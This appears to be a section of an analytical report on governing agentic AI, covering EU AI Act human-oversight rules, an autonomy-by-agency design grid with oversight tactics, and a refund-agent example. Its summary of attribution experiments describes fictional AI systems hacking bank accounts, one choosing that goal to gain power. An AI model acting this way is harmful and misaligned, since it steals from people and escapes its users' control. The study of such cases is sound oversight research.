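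Recruitment software shows the opposite effect. X0PA, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses agents to help evaluate job candidates but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. Under the EU Act, such a system would normally be high-risk even though people make those decisions. In Singapore's framework, the sensitivity of recruitment is one of several factors the organisation considers.

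Design still affects whether a system counts as high-risk. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

The second way is through Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

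- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Under the EU AI Act, oversight measures for high-risk systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy is therefore one factor in how strong the oversight must be, but the Act gives no method for measuring autonomy. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

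Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Version 4 has a stop button, but if refunds were a high-risk use, it would probably be a problem that its clerk cannot override or reverse individual payments. Version 3 would do better on paper, although a clerk with 2,000 approvals a day would be very prone to trusting the system too much, which the article warns about.

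Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law in August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should therefore check the current consolidated text for the applicable date rather than rely on the 2024 version.

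The general rules for AI systems also apply to agents. In their 2026 review, Raji and Bashir found that neither the EU nor the United States had a governance framework specifically for agentic AI.

### Five levels of autonomy by five of agency

Developers who must meet such rules need to know which design changes would help. Safin and Balta, in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, published in May 2026, offer a grid for this purpose. One axis has Feng and colleagues' five user roles, from operator to observer. The other has five levels of agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect:

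| Agency level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and write about material it receives |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, such as a form checker |
| 3 | Read outside sources but change nothing |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final filing |

Reversibility is a property of the action, so a payment is at level 5 whether or not a person approves it. This separates the two axes better than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles do, because one approval step in those profiles can lower both autonomy and efficacy.

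Safin and Balta nevertheless argue that developers cannot choose the two levels independently. The less a person is involved, the fewer mistakes that person can correct, so a highly autonomous system needs tighter limits on what it can do. They sketch curves through designs they consider equally viable, but the curves are not based on a formula or data.

They then describe six tactics for moving a system around the grid:

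| Tactic | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The system always pauses at a set step | Lowers autonomy |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it is unsure or outside its remit | Lowers autonomy |
| Multi-agent delegation | A subagent takes over a task that a person did | Raises autonomy |
| Tool provisioning | The developer adds or removes tools | Raises or lowers agency |
| Tool fencing | The tool rejects certain targets or inputs | Lowers agency |
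| Write staging | Changes remain drafts until someone commits them | Lowers agency |

Delegation raises autonomy only if the subagent replaces a person. Version 4 divides one agent's work among several subagents, so the clerk's role stays the same.

In one worked example, a public-sector system receives emails, PDFs and receipts, assigns each to a department, and emails that department a summary. The developers reused an existing document system, blocked every operation the task did not need, and added tools for extracting text and sending email. One subagent summarises each document, and another explains the proposed classification, which leaves a record for auditors.

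The developers considered having an expert approve every email, but as the classifier became more accurate, they used escalation instead. Documents with a confidence score below a threshold go to an expert, and the system sends the rest by itself. The system is therefore at agency level 4, with autonomy at level 5 for most documents and level 4 for uncertain ones.

The example gives neither error rates nor the threshold, so readers cannot judge whether removing the checkpoint was wise. The classifier may also assign high confidence to a wrong classification, in which case the system never escalates the document.

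The agency level is questionable too. Safin and Balta count the emails as reversible because their recipients can correct a mistake, whereas IMDA lists sending communications among irreversible actions. A colleague can easily forward a misdirected receipt, but if the email contains someone's medical details, the wrong person has already seen them. A regulator could not use the boundary between levels 4 and 5 as a threshold without saying whose harm counts when judging whether an action is reversible.

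With the clerk acting for the user, the refund versions seem to fit the grid as follows:

| Version | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5: nobody reviews anything | 5: the code makes payments |
| 2 | 4: the clerk approves each payment | 4 if the refund is a draft that the clerk releases, otherwise 5 |
| 3 | 4: the clerk approves every tool call | 5: the model can request payments |
| 4 | 5: the clerk observes | 5: the agents can request payments |

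Versions 1 and 4 share a square, because neither axis records who chooses the next step. They are in the corner that Safin and Balta describe as the hardest to reach in practice, although a developer could write Version 1 in a few lines. The placement also assumes that the surrounding code counts toward the agency level, since the model in Version 1 has no tools and would be at level 1 on its own.

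The tactics are more useful than the coordinates. The shop could add write staging to Version 4, so that refunds wait as drafts until the clerk releases them. It could also fence the payment tool so that it rejects refunds above €50 and second refunds for the same order. With 200 complaints a day, each about one order, the agents could pay out at most €10,000 a day. This would greatly reduce the possible loss, but the system would stay at agency level 5 because the payments would be just as hard to undo.

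### Who people think caused the harm

Autonomy also affects whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments that tested this. Participants from the UK and the US read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

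In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the next, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In the last, the AI chose both the goal and the method, in order to gain power. The average ratings were:

| What the AI chose | AI caused it | User caused it | AI to blame | User to blame |
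|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People assigned more responsibility to the AI when it chose the method. Carro and Lagnado see this as an effect of autonomy, but the users also behaved differently, since the first ordered a crime and the second made an innocent request. The last two rows are a better test because neither user asked for anything illegal, and people's judgments of how far the AI caused the loss did not differ significantly between them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that responsibility shifts steadily to an AI as it becomes more autonomous.

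In the third experiment, an AI ordered the hacking and a person carried it out. Participants gave the person a causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that carried out the same order from a person. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer an important cause and rated the user lower, and the drop was significant when the user had only asked for money. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

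The last experiment suggests that describing a system's architecture can affect these judgements. It split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. The split may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups were recruited for different experiments and the longer story also gave more detail about what the AI did. A company might still benefit if an incident report focused on its subagents and tools.

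No person approved the AI's actions in any of the stories, so the results provide little evidence about how people would judge a refund clerk who approved a fraudulent claim after three seconds. The results also reflect ordinary people's intuitions about fictional cases. Those intuitions may influence courts but do not determine legal liability.

Singapore's IMDA holds organisations and the people who oversee agents accountable at every level of autonomy. Jasmin Lau, a minister of state, likewise told parliament that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", AsiaOne reports. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise reduce its responsibility by taking human staff out of the process.

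### Rules about use and rules about properties

A rule based on use is easier to apply than one based on autonomy. An inspector can usually establish that software screens job applicants without having to settle whether its autonomy is at level 3 or 4. Autonomy is hard to measure, since raters did not always agree even when they could look up the settings in an application's code.

Such a rule is also harder to avoid by redesigning the product. If strict duties began at autonomy level 5, a vendor could move its product to level 4 by adding an approval button, even if customers clicked it without reading. Autonomy certificates would have the same weakness unless the certifier also tested whether people used the button properly. Under the EU Act, recruitment software with such a button would still normally be high-risk.

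Providers can still avoid use-based rules by describing a product's purpose narrowly or arguing that it only does preparatory work. General-purpose agents are particularly difficult to cover with these rules because the same software may book trips and rank job applicants. The Act partly addresses this by holding an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose responsible as its provider.

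The main disadvantage of looking at use alone is that it misses differences between systems with the same purpose. If the shop replaced Version 2 with Version 4, its duties under the high-risk rules would not change, although the agents could pay without approval. If it instead used Version 2's router to sort job applications, the system could become high-risk with almost the same code. Rules based on a system's properties, such as those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour, would cover the first change.

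Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no central authority. They do this because an agent's use and properties don't fully account for what happens when agents from different organisations interact. If customers began sending their own agents to claim refunds, the shop could no longer control every agent in the exchange, even if its own system stayed the same.

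Under the EU AI Act, a system's purpose determines whether it needs oversight, and its autonomy helps determine how much. This combination could work without a single agreed score for autonomy. A provider could document which actions the system takes without approval, which of those a person can reverse, and how many decisions each overseer handles per hour. An inspector could check all three against the system's permissions and logs.
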